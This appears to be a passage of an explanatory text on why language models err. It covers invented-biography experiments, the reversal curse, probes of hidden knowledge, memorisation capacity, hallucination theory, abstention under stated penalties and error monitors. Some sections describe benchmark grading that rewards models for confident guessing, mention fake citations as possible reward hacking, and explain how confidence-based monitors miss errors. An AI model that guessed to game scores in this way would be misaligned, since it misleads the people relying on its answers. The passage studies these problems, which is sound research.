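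The random-label experiment also shows how much test accuracy depends on architecture. With true labels, the MLP and the Inception network both reached 100% on the same 50,000 training images, and the MLP had slightly more weights. On test images, the MLP scored 52% and the Inception network 86%. More data would probably narrow this gap, but changing the architecture raised accuracy by about 33 points with no new data. If an architecture cannot represent the answer, as with the twelve-unit networks fitted to a parabola, some error remains however much data there is. Optimisation can also fail. Zhang and colleagues found that AlexNet, which had fitted random labels almost perfectly, failed to converge on them once they switched on weight decay.

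## Language models trained on invented biographies

A language model is a network trained to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) from the text before it. People usually test what it knows by asking questions. If a model trained on web text correctly answers a question about Abraham Lincoln's birthplace, the answer could come from a biography or from a copy of the same question, and it is hard to tell which. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) avoided this problem in Part 3.1 of *Physics of Language Models* by inventing all the facts.

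### One hundred thousand invented people

Allen-Zhu and Li invented 100,000 people, each with a full name and six attributes. They picked five of the attributes at random, from 67,200 birth dates, 200 birth cities, 300 universities, 100 majors and 263 employers. The sixth, city of work, was the location of the employer's headquarters. Anya Briar Forger, for example, was born in Princeton on October 2, 1996, studied communications at MIT, and worked for Meta in Menlo Park. A program wrote a six-sentence biography of each person, with one sentence per attribute, choosing each sentence from about 50 templates.

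The researchers first trained a network of 124 million weights, built like OpenAI's early model GPT-2, on the biographies of all 100,000 people. Then they fine-tuned it (trained it further on a narrower task) on six questions and answers about each of 50,000 of these people. They asked it the same six questions about the other 50,000 and counted only exact answers as correct. The biographies contained every answer, and the fine-tuning showed the network what the questions looked like.

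| Biographies of each person in the training set | Accuracy on the other 50,000 people |
|---|---|
| One, sentences in the standard order | 9.7% |
| One, sentences shuffled | 4.4% |
| Five with different wording, standard order | 41% |
| Five with the same wording, each shuffled | 70% |
| Five with different wording, each shuffled | 96.6% |

With one biography per person, the network memorised the text almost perfectly. When it read a biography from the training set, it predicted the first token of each attribute correctly more than 99% of the time. Its 9.7% accuracy on questions overstates how well it could retrieve these facts. Accuracy on birth dates was 33% because the date always came straight after the name, and answering "New York" every time would get 13.7% of the work cities right. A network with 682 million weights that went through the biographies 1,350 times did no better.

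The test questions are in-distribution by the standard definition, because the same random generator produced both halves of the population and the questions had the same form. The network's wrong answers are therefore in-distribution errors about facts stated explicitly in the training set. Allen-Zhu and Li call the test questions out-of-distribution (OOD) because the network had never trained on a question about those people.

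### Reciting a sentence without being able to answer a question about it

Training adjusts the weights to make each token likely given the text before it. Anya has only one biography, so whenever the network predicts her employer, the preceding text gives her name, birth date, birth city, university and major in the same words. The network can make the prediction from any detail or combination of details that identifies her. Birth date and birth city alone have 13.4 million possible combinations, so fewer than 1% of the 100,000 people share both with anyone else. The network can therefore learn that the person born in Princeton on October 2, 1996 works for Meta without ever connecting Meta with the name Anya Briar Forger.

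A question about her employer includes her name but none of the other cues. The weights that produced "Meta" in the biography responded to a date and a city, and the question contains neither. Fine-tuning on questions about the first 50,000 people does not solve this problem. It lets the network memorise answers for those people, but the questions contain no information about anyone else.

Allen-Zhu and Li checked this account with probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read information from a network's hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes at each token. They froze the trained network almost entirely, fed it biographies, and tried to predict all six attributes from the hidden state just before each one appeared. In the network trained on one biography per person, the probe identified the employer about 2% of the time at every earlier point, then almost always at the word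 just before the employer's name. In the network trained on five reworded and shuffled biographies per person, it identified all six attributes almost perfectly at the first point, after the name but before any attribute. A second probe, given only the name, succeeded on much the same datasets where the network could answer questions.

A failed probe shows only that a simple classifier cannot read the fact at that point. The network might still store it there in a more complicated form. But Allen-Zhu and Li could not extract the fact by fine-tuning either, even when they varied the settings widely.

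Shuffling helps because the employer sometimes lands in the first sentence, where the name is the only cue. With five random orders, this happens at least once for about 60% of people (1 − (5/6)⁵). Accuracy was well above 60%, so the network probably learned from these people to attach attributes to names, and did so even for people whose own biographies did not require it. In another experiment that supports this, Allen-Zhu and Li added 100,000 "celebrities" with five varied biographies each, and fine-tuned only on questions about the celebrities. Accuracy on the original people, who still had one shuffled biography each, rose from 4.4% to 86.8%. Adding general text from an encyclopedia and books did not have this effect.

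The timing of the questions also affects accuracy. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed questions about half the people into training from the start, accuracy on questions about the other half reached 86.6%, even with only one biography per person. So two networks can train on the same facts, fit them equally well, and still differ greatly in which questions they can answer correctly.

### Facts that work in one direction

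A network may be able to recall a fact about a named person but do little else with it. In Part 3.2 of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) started with the network trained on five reworded and shuffled biographies per person, which answered nearly all direct questions correctly. It could give a person's full birth date yet fail when asked for the year alone. After fine-tuning on 10,000 people, it correctly answered whether someone was born in an even-numbered month 76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They also ranked the 100 majors arbitrarily and asked which of two people had the higher-ranked major. After fine-tuning on 50,000 people, accuracy was 53.9%, compared with 50.5% for the baseline.

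When the network first wrote out the two majors, its accuracy on the same comparison was 99.6%. The written majors become part of the text from which the network predicts its next token, so it no longer has to retrieve and compare them in a single step. Training on examples with the majors written out did not help when the network had to answer without writing them.

When given all six of a person's attributes, the network almost never produced even the person's first name. Accuracy improved only when the biographies themselves placed some attributes before the name.

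Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) independently found the same failure and named it in *The Reversal Curse*. They fine-tuned GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion weights, on invented facts such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". Each set had 30 facts, each phrased 30 ways, with the name and description always in the same order.

| Order in the training text | Asked in the same order | Asked in reverse |
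|---|---|---|
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |

When Berglund and colleagues gave the model a description that had always followed a name in training, the model assigned the correct name no higher probability than a random one. Adding other facts to the training data in both orders, so that the model could learn the pattern, did not change this result. The model can do the logic, since language models easily reverse a statement when it is in the prompt.

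Berglund and colleagues also asked GPT-4 about the parents of 1,000 celebrities. It could name the parent 79% of the time, but when given the parent's name, it could name the child only 33% of the time. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but not Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. This is weaker evidence, since nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order occurred in GPT-4's training text.

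The usual explanation for the reversal curse, given in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026), is that a sentence of the form "A is B" trains the network to predict B from text containing A, but not to predict A from B. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* that more text does not remove the problem, because word frequencies follow Zipf's law, so some facts remain rare however large the collection is.

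Most remedies supply the missing direction. Golovneva and colleagues trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact, and greatly improved their performance on reversed questions. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, changed the fine-tuning data and raised the score of a model with a billion weights from almost zero to 50%. Ordinary text may already help somewhat, since *RECALL* (2025) reports that passages that recur in the training text can link later text back to earlier text.

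Changing the training task can also work. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, a model trained to fill in blanked-out passages, scored about 80% on one reversal test, compared with 0% for Meta's Llama. But fill-in-the-blank training does not always work. In Part 3.1, a network trained to restore missing words failed on most attributes even in the forward direction, because it learned to predict "Bellevue" from the neighbouring "WA" rather than from the person's name.

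Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, examined how such training succeeds. Reversal worked only if the training explicitly made the network predict the first entity as well as the second, and the hidden states looked as if the network held two separate entries, one per direction. On this evidence the remedies add a second fact instead of teaching the network that the two statements are equivalent. (Language models do sometimes work out things their training text never states, which is the subject of a later case.)

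### Facts that larger models store but do not recall

The biography networks were small, and their failures could have been peculiar to artificial text. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, looked for unexpressed facts in three public models with 7 to 9 billion weights, which had trained on ordinary text. They defined knowledge through ranking. Take a question q, all pairs of a right answer a and a wrong answer b, and some score S computed from the model. The degree of knowledge is

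K = the share of pairs (a, b) for which S(q, a) > S(q, b).

An external score uses only the probabilities the model assigns to tokens, such as the probability of producing the answer, or of replying "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. An internal score may also use the hidden states. A model has hidden knowledge if some internal score gives a clearly higher average K than every external one.

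Gekhman and colleagues asked each model roughly 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question, added the right one if the model had not produced it, and used another language model to grade every answer. Their internal score came from a linear probe trained on separate questions.

One question asked which company makes the Volvo B58, which is a bus. BMW makes an engine also called the B58. Google's model Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 76% and "Volvo" about 1%, and it never produced "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts. A monitor that accepts high-probability answers would have accepted "BMW". Two right answers and four wrong ones make eight pairs of a right and a wrong answer. Ranking the answers by Gemma's probability of producing them put three of those pairs in the correct order, so K was 0.375. The probe ranked both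 right answers first, so its K was 1.

Across the three models, the probe's average K was 40% higher, in relative terms, than that of the best external score. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. In about 7% of questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though none of the model's 1,000 attempts was right. Choosing the sampled answer that the probe ranked highest raised accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. Accuracy would have reached 32.0% if the right answer had always been among the candidates.

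These numbers probably overstate what the models know in any ordinary sense. The probe was trained on answers marked right or wrong, but the external scores were not, so some of the gap may come from that training. Recognising an answer in a list is also easier than producing it. Still, the result shows that hidden states can separate right answers from wrong ones when the output probabilities do not, which is useful for detecting errors whether or not it counts as knowledge.

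Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested larger models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, without access to the models' weights. They say a model "encodes" a fact if it can supply the fact after reading the original article up to that point, either by continuing the sentence or by answering a question. It "knows" the fact if it can also answer four questions about it without the article, two in the original direction and two reversed. They asked each question eight times and counted it as passed if more than half of the gradable responses were correct.

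GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, both since superseded, encoded 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall 26–34% of them when they answered without reasoning first. Larger models encode more facts, but they do not necessarily recall a larger share of the facts they encode. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of facts encoded rose from 15% with 1 billion weights to 77% with 27 billion, while failures to recall encoded facts became more common.

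A model counts as encoding a fact if it passes either of two tasks, but as knowing it only if it passes all four questions. The stricter test for knowing widens the gap between the percentages. A gap remains even without the reversed questions, since GPT-5 failed on about 17% of encoded facts when asked in the original direction.

Failures were concentrated on facts from obscure pages. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of the facts from the least-visited fifth of the pages and 99.5% from the most-visited fifth. Among the facts it encoded, it recalled 63.3% and 84.6%. (Facts that appear once or never in the training text are harder still, and have a case of their own.)

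Calderon and colleagues also reinterpret the reversal curse as a failure of recall. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of encoded facts in the original direction and 74% in reverse, but across the thirteen models, reversed multiple-choice questions were no harder than direct ones. The researchers infer that the models hold the association in both directions. However, a model could also answer a reversed multiple-choice question by retrieving each name's description in the forward direction and choosing the name whose description matches. Well-known facts have probably also appeared in both orders somewhere on the web, unlike the invented facts that GPT-3 could not reverse at all.

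When models designed to reason in writing did so before answering, they recovered 40–65% of the facts that they encoded but could not recall directly, compared with only 5–20% of the facts that they did not encode. This difference suggests that the reasoning mostly helps them retrieve stored facts and seldom lets them derive new ones. Whether such a model "knows" a fact therefore depends partly on how much text it is allowed to write before it answers.

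### How many facts fit in the weights

Lack of room does not explain the biography networks' failures. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in Part 3.3 of *Physics of Language Models*, measured how much factual information a network can store. A choice among n equally likely options contains log₂ n bits, so one invented person's attributes amount to

log₂(2 × 67,200 × 200 × 300 × 100 × 263) ≈ 47.6 bits.

The factor of 2 accounts for the pronoun, and the city of work adds no information because it follows from the employer. Allen-Zhu and Li calculated how many of these bits, including those in the names, a network had learned by subtracting its remaining uncertainty about them from the total. They ignored how well it predicted the rest of each sentence.

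Networks of 1 million to 500 million weights stored about 2 bits per weight when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit when each appeared 100 times. None exceeded 2.3 bits per weight. At 100 appearances, filling seven-eighths of the training text with junk cut the capacity for useful facts by a factor of 20. Putting a special marker before the useful text reduced that loss to a factor of 2. The network of 124 million weights in Part 3.1 could not answer questions about its 100,000 people, although at 2 bits per weight it had room for 248 million bits, roughly 40 times the 6 million or so needed to store the facts about them, including their names.

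Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, obtained a higher figure by a different method. They trained small networks on strings of 64 tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token contains 11 bits that can't be predicted from the other tokens, so if a string can be encoded in fewer bits with the help of the trained network, the network must have memorised something about it. As they enlarged the dataset, the total amount memorised levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. Doubling the numerical precision of the weights raised it only from 3.51 to 3.83.

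*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) combines the two results into a range of 2 to 4 bits. That range may be too narrow, because *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used the method of Morris and colleagues with random labels and a different set-up, and obtained about 0.8 bits. Two bits is therefore a reasonable working value for facts, but it is not universal.

A model with 8 billion weights, the size of the smallest version in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), can hold 16 billion bits, or 2 gigabytes, at 2 bits per weight. Morris and colleagues put the training text of one such model at 15 trillion tokens. Llama 3's tokens average 3.94 characters in English, and a character takes about one byte, so the text is roughly 60 terabytes. (Morris and colleagues give around 7 terabytes, which is too little for uncompressed text.) The text is about 30,000 times larger than the model's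 capacity for facts, or about 16,000 times larger if each weight holds 3.6 bits.

The model cannot contain a copy of its training text, but it could still hold much more than one part in 30,000 of what the text says, because the 2 gigabytes measure distinct facts and the 60 terabytes measure characters. Anya's biography takes about 330 characters to convey 47.6 bits, or about 6 bytes. If a thousand versions of it appear in training, as the figure of 2 bits per weight assumes, the text grows to 330,000 characters but the facts still take up 6 bytes. Sixty terabytes of such biographies would contain only about 1.1 gigabytes of facts about people's attributes, which an 8-billion-weight model could in principle store in full.

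Real text is harder to study than invented biographies because some facts appear a million times and others once, and a model also uses weights for grammar, style and everything else that helps it predict the next word. Morris and colleagues found that small networks trained on real text memorised individual passages until they reached capacity. With more text than that, the networks memorised less about each passage and predicted new text better. One explanation the researchers mention is that a network that can no longer store passages separately has to share information between them.

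## Language models asked for birthdays they saw once or never

Every fact that the biography networks failed to recall was in their training data. People also ask language models about facts that the training text never contained, and the models often answer anyway. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a public model with about 600 billion weights, for the birthday of the paper's first author, Adam Tauman Kalai. They told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 03-07, 15-06 and 01-01, all of which were wrong because Kalai's birthday is in the autumn.

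Researchers call a plausible falsehood like this a hallucination. Kalai and colleagues explain it in two parts. Pretraining, the first stage of training, produces a base model that predicts text, and this model will make such errors even if its training text contains none. Post-training, which turns the base model into an assistant, could remove many of them, but the usual tests reward guessing. The first part of their explanation extends a theorem that Kalai and Vempala proved in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023).

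### From writing statements to judging them

The proof converts a model that writes statements into one that classifies them as valid or as errors. It starts with a finite set of plausible statements, divided into valid ones, V, and errors, E. The training text contains only valid statements, drawn from a distribution p. The trained model assigns a probability p̂(x) to each statement x, and its error rate, err, is the total probability it assigns to errors.

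To use the model as a judge, draw half of a test set from p and the other half uniformly from E. The judge accepts a statement if p̂(x) is greater than 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors, and rejects it otherwise. If err_judge is the share of the test set that it misjudges, then

err ≥ 2 · err_judge − |V|/|E| − δ.

Here δ is the gap between the total probability the model gives to the statements the judge accepts and the total p gives them. If δ is small and errors far outnumber valid statements, the model writes false statements at least about twice as often as it misjudges whether a statement is valid.

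The judge can make two kinds of mistake:

- It accepts an error. That statement makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test set, but the model writes it with a probability above 1/|E|, which is more than twice as much.
- It rejects valid statements. If these have total probability q under p, they make up q/2 of the test set. The model also gives a total probability of about q, to within δ, to the statements below the threshold. At most |V|/|E| of this can belong to valid statements, because there are only |V| of them and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest is probability that the model gives to errors.

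The inequality also covers errors that do not come from missing facts. An old-fashioned model that predicts each word from only the previous two cannot reliably choose between "her mind" and "his mind" after "completely out of", because the "She" or "He" that determines the answer came too early in the sentence. Kalai and colleagues show that any such model is wrong at least half the time on this pair of sentences, however much text it trains on.

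### The share of birthdays that appear once

Kalai and Vempala distinguish arbitrary facts from systematic ones. A systematic fact, such as 572 < 120,523, follows from rules that a model can learn, and their theorem gives no reason to expect errors on it. A model can't infer an arbitrary fact, such as a birthday, from the rest of the text, so if the training text never stated it, the model can only guess, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right.

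The error rate therefore depends on how many questions concern people whose birthdays never appeared. The statistician I. J. Good, developing an idea of Alan Turing's, showed how to estimate this from the people who appeared exactly once. Suppose each statement or question concerns person c with probability q_c. In a training set of N statements, the expected share about people who appear exactly once is

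Σ q_c (1 − q_c)^(N−1),

and the chance that a new question concerns someone who never appeared is

Σ q_c (1 − q_c)^N.

The two sums are almost equal, since each term differs only by a factor of 1 − q_c, which is close to 1 for anyone rare. (The two figures of 17% in Feldman's model of rare images agree for the same reason.)

Kalai and colleagues call the share of training statements about people who appear once the singleton rate, sr. They prove that, with at least 99% probability, a model trained on N statements about birthdays has

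err ≥ sr − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

Suppose the text contains 100 million statements of birthdays, and 20 million of them are the only mention of that person's birthday. Then sr is 0.20, the second term is 0.005 and the third is 0.015, so a model with δ = 0 gets at least 18% of birthdays wrong. Kalai and colleagues also give an algorithm that produces a calibrated model with an error rate of at most 20.1% in this example, so the lower bound could not be much higher. The bound is much weaker for small datasets, falling to about 8% for a million statements with the same singleton rate.

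Out of 1,000 new questions from the same source, about 200 would be about people whose birthdays never appeared, and the model would probably guess at most one of these correctly. The theorem predicts errors only about these people. It uses the number of people who appeared once to estimate how many such questions there will be, and the model may well answer correctly about those who appeared once.

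The bound depends on several assumptions.

| Assumption | If it does not hold |
|---|---|
| Training statements and new questions are independent draws from one distribution | Questions from elsewhere may raise the error rate |
| Every training statement is true | Errors in the text may raise it further |
| Each birthday is random and unrelated to the others | A pattern could let the model work out unseen birthdays, and the bound fails |
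| There is one way to write each date | Several ways may raise the error rate |
| Each question has many more wrong answers than right ones | The bound weakens, and for true-or-false questions it says nothing |
| The model is calibrated, so δ is near 0 | The bound falls by δ |
| The model replies "I don't know" only about as often as the training text does | δ grows, and the bound falls |

This calibration requirement is weak because it involves only one threshold, and Kalai and colleagues expect base models to meet it. If δ were large, multiplying every probability above the threshold by some constant and then rescaling all the probabilities to add up to 1 would improve the model's predictions, so training would not yet have reached its optimum. They also cite measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, in which the base model was well calibrated and became less so after reinforcement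 learning.

The last assumption, calibration, is the easiest for developers to break. Kalai and Vempala left "I don't know" out of their analysis. The 2025 version allows it in the training text, but a calibrated model then produces it at the rate the text does, not whenever it lacks the fact. Suppose the text always gives a date, and a model says "I don't know" to exactly the 20% of questions that it cannot answer. It makes no errors, but it gives all its probability to statements above the threshold, while p gives them only 80%, so δ is 0.2 and the lower bound disappears. A poorly calibrated model won't necessarily answer "I don't know", though. One that confidently answers "January 1" to the same questions has nearly the same δ and gets almost all of them wrong.

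The theorem therefore applies to base models and does not make errors inevitable in finished products. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, also says that errors are not inevitable, because models can abstain when they are uncertain.

*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025), by Miranda Miao and Michael Kearns, tested the relationship empirically. Hallucination depended on the singleton rate and on calibration, as the theory predicts. But the exact coefficients varied so much with the data and the type and size of model that Miao and Kearns relied only on the direction of the effects. Counting singletons is therefore not enough to calculate a model's error rate.

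### Errors without distribution shift

These errors don't require a change of distribution. The new questions come from the same source as the training text, and Kalai and Vempala stress that the errors arise "even in an ideal, unchanging world with perfect training data". A wrong birthday for someone who never appeared in that text is an in-distribution error, like the classifier's error on a hairless cat, so a perfect out-of-distribution (OOD) monitor would accept the question. Kalai and colleagues list distribution shift as a separate cause of errors. Their example is asking whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier, a question that may be rare in training text.

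A monitor that flagged unfamiliar names would catch some of the wrong birthdays, but it would miss errors about the many people whose names appear often in training text that never mentions their birthdays.

Models also make errors that the singleton rate cannot explain. Invented references are among the best-known hallucinations, even though most titles appear several times on the web because authors advertise their publications. Kalai and colleagues attribute such errors to models that represent the facts poorly. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) offers another explanation. If a model has too little memory to separate facts from non-facts perfectly, the most memory-efficient solution gives some non-facts the same high confidence as the facts. The paper reports this pattern in a network with 15,145 weights. A monitor that relies on the model's confidence would miss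 these errors.

### Grading that rewards a guess

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an "I don't know", so any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. On 1,000 unknown birthdays, a model that always guesses would score about 2.7 points on average and make about 997 false statements. It would still rank above a model that always abstains, which would score zero but make no false statements. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found only one that gave any credit for expressing uncertainty.

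They propose keeping the existing benchmarks but telling the model, in each question, how much a mistake costs. For a confidence threshold t, a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t). A model with probability p of being right can expect

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

from answering, which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. The table shows what a model with a 60% chance of being right should do.

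| Threshold t | Cost of a mistake | Expected score for answering | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.60 | Answer |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.20 | Answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.60 | Abstain |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.00 | Abstain |

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested the proposal in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, using 4,326 short factual questions. The models were GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, all since superseded. The researchers added a simple safeguard in which the model answers twice, compares its answers, and abstains if they disagree. When the question included no scoring rule, the safeguard reduced GPT-5's errors but also lowered its accuracy from 49% to 42%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the question included a penalty of 1 per mistake, the safeguard raised GPT-5's score from 0.18 to 0.30.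 The other three models showed the same pattern.

The experiment shows that accuracy scores can discourage developers from adopting a useful safeguard, but not that such scores caused existing models to guess. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) makes the related criticism that the 2025 paper attributes hallucination to both missing knowledge and bad incentives but does not separate them empirically.

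### Objections, and tests of stated penalties

*Innovation* (2026) points out that the original Kalai–Vempala framework defines truth only by the source of the training text. A model trained on Wikipedia counts as hallucinating whenever it produces a statement absent from Wikipedia, even if the statement is true. The 2025 version avoids this by letting the analyst decide which statements are errors.

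*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) makes a more basic objection. It argues that hallucination is a structural property of the transformer, the architecture behind most language models, so changing incentives cannot remove it. Kalai and colleagues had offered a counterexample to claims that hallucination is inevitable. Their system answers questions using a database and a calculator, and responds "I don't know" to everything else. It makes no errors, but it isn't a trained transformer. The counterexample shows that a language model can avoid hallucinating, but not that the usual training can produce one that is also broadly useful.

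Stating the penalty helps only if the model can estimate its chance of being right and acts on that estimate. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes that a scoring rule provides the incentive but not the estimate. In Kalai and colleagues' 2026 experiment, all four models abstained more as the stated penalty rose. But when the penalty was 3 or 9 points, every model's total score without the safeguard was negative, so each would have scored higher by never answering.

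Smaller models did worse. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested twelve versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion weights on short factual questions, and found that the wording of the prompt affected how often they abstained far more than the threshold did. At a threshold of 0.75, the models abstained on 20% of questions. Adding a line that told them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. But with that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the abstention rate by 0.8 percentage points. Without the line, the higher threshold also made the models abstain slightly less.

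Moon also told the models the probability that their answer was correct, so that they only had to compare it with the threshold. Their choices still barely depended on the threshold. Some models' choices depended about as much on their own assessment as on the stated probability, so a failure to compare the two numbers may not fully explain this result.

Training a single model to follow any stated threshold has also proved difficult. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026), which tries to do so, reports that one earlier team blamed its failure on noise from training across the full range of thresholds, and that another argued that a model of limited capacity cannot suit every penalty at once.

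### Whether a model can tell which answers it knows

A developer could instead extract an estimate from the model and let a separate program apply the threshold. Kadavath and colleagues introduced two estimates of this kind in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). P(True) is the probability the model gives to "true" when asked whether its proposed answer is correct. Before the model proposes an answer, P(IK), for "I know", estimates whether it will be able to answer the question. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites their work as evidence that larger models are reasonably calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions and can evaluate their own answers.

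Moon recalibrated P(True) on answers already marked right or wrong, so that a value of 0.7 meant about a 70% chance of being right. He then accepted only answers whose P(True) was above the threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, he accepted answers to 46% of the questions, and 71% of those answers were right. When the models decided for themselves whether to answer, given the line about abstaining, they answered only 7% of the questions and got 82% of those right. The average score was higher with the threshold because the additional answers more than made up for the lower accuracy.

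The result depended on where the marked answers came from. When Moon recalibrated P(True) on the trivia questions in TriviaQA and applied it to those in PopQA with a threshold of 0.75, it scored worse than never answering. An error monitor can therefore fail on a new dataset even if it measures the right thing.

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for such estimates inside the network using sparse autoencoders, which break a hidden state into a few active components from a large learned set. Some of these components indicated whether the model recognised a name, such as an athlete's or a film's, as one it could recall facts about. The researchers found the components in a base model, but changing their strength in the chat version affected whether it refused to answer. They suggest that post-training repurposed an existing mechanism.

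Anthropic's paper *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) described a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. By default, the model refused to answer. Features that respond to familiar names suppressed the refusal, so the model answered a question about the basketball player Michael Jordan but declined one about an invented Michael Batkin. When the researchers activated the features for known answers, the model answered that Batkin played chess.

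The mechanism can also fail without interference. Asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model gave the title of a famous paper that he did not write. The researchers think his name was familiar enough to suppress the refusal, although the model could not recall one of his papers. Like other measures of familiarity, recognising a name shows that the model has some information about a person, but not that it has the particular fact requested.

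A more direct way to look for errors is to train a probe on the model's hidden states. Gekhman and colleagues found that such a probe could rank right answers above wrong ones that the model preferred, and studies from 2026 extend this finding in several ways.

In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026), a probe read the hidden state at the end of a programming task, before the model had written any code. It predicted whether the code would pass its tests with an AUROC of 0.88, compared with 0.66 for the length of the task description alone. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tested a model that runs its layers repeatedly. For 412 answers whose first 48 tokens of reasoning did not yet state a result, it used the hidden states to predict whether the final answer would be right. The AUROC was 0.76, compared with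 0.52, close to guessing, for simple features of the visible text. Only 45 of the answers were wrong, so the estimate is imprecise.

In one task in *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe recovered the right answer on 74% of the trials in which the model had answered incorrectly.

These results show that hidden states contain information about errors, but signals that are easier to obtain may contain much of it too. In the study of the looped model, predictions from the hidden states were no better than those of a language model fine-tuned to judge the visible text. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026) probed six code-writing models that work by diffusion, refining a whole passage step by step instead of writing it token by token. The probes detected errors in all six models but were not consistently better than the models' ordinary confidence. Training a probe also requires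 answers marked right or wrong, so a probe may perform worse on a different dataset, as P(True) did.

### Easy questions that current models get wrong

Questions about birthdays are hard because the information is missing. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026), a benchmark from Google, instead uses questions that contain all the information needed to answer them, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Kelly and colleagues wrote 136 questions and three close variants of each, 544 in total, and tested 18 models. At least three out of four people had solved each original question, usually in about a minute.

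Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model in a panel of earlier models had got wrong, so the error rates are probably higher than they would be on ordinary questions of similar difficulty. Most of the tested models, including all the strongest, came out after the questions were complete.

The benchmark measures both single-try accuracy and consistency, which is the chance that a model answers all four versions of a question correctly four times each. The five most consistent models scored as follows.

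| Model | Single-try accuracy | All 16 answers right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |

The average consistency of these five is 85.8%. Kelly and colleagues calculated it from six answers to each version of a question, and one wrong answer can lower it a lot. Suppose a model gets one version right five times out of six and the other three versions right every time. Its single-try accuracy is 95.8%, but its consistency on that question is 33%, because only 5 of the 15 ways to choose four answers from those six avoid the wrong one.

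Models make some errors only occasionally and others on every attempt. If each of GPT-6.2 Astra's answers had an independent 2.2% chance of being wrong, all 16 would be right only 70% of the time. The actual figure is much higher because most of the model's errors come from a few questions it gets wrong on every attempt. Across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall in consistency comes from questions a model never answered correctly. A safeguard that compares two answers and abstains if they differ can catch occasional errors, but it will miss an error the model repeats.

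Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and longer reasoning did little to help. When Kelly and colleagues switched Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high reasoning effort, its consistency rose by 42 percentage points on mathematical and algorithmic questions but only 3 on vision questions.

The close variants also test whether familiarity predicts error. They differ from the original in details such as names or layout, so a monitor that measures how familiar a question looks should score all four versions about the same. Yet the twelve most consistent models got only one version wrong in 61–85% of the question families with any error, and answered the other three correctly every time. In 8% of the wrong answers, the model accepted a false premise or answered the well-known form of a question and missed a changed detail. One such error is giving the textbook answer to a famous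 riddle after the test's designers had changed its key condition, which a model could do only because it had learned the original.

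## Networks that learn things their training data never states

A language model can get some facts right that its training text never states, if they follow from what the text does say. It can only guess an unstated birthday, because no other fact determines the date. *Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs* (Evans, 2026) gives the example of asking who won the Nobel Prize for literature in the year Taylor Swift was born. A model that immediately answers "Camilo José Cela" has probably combined two facts, her birth in 1989 and the 1989 prize, since few texts mention both people. Evans calls this out-of-context reasoning because the reasoning steps do not appear in the model's context. They happen inside the network as it computes the answer, or earlier, during training.

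### A city identified from its distances

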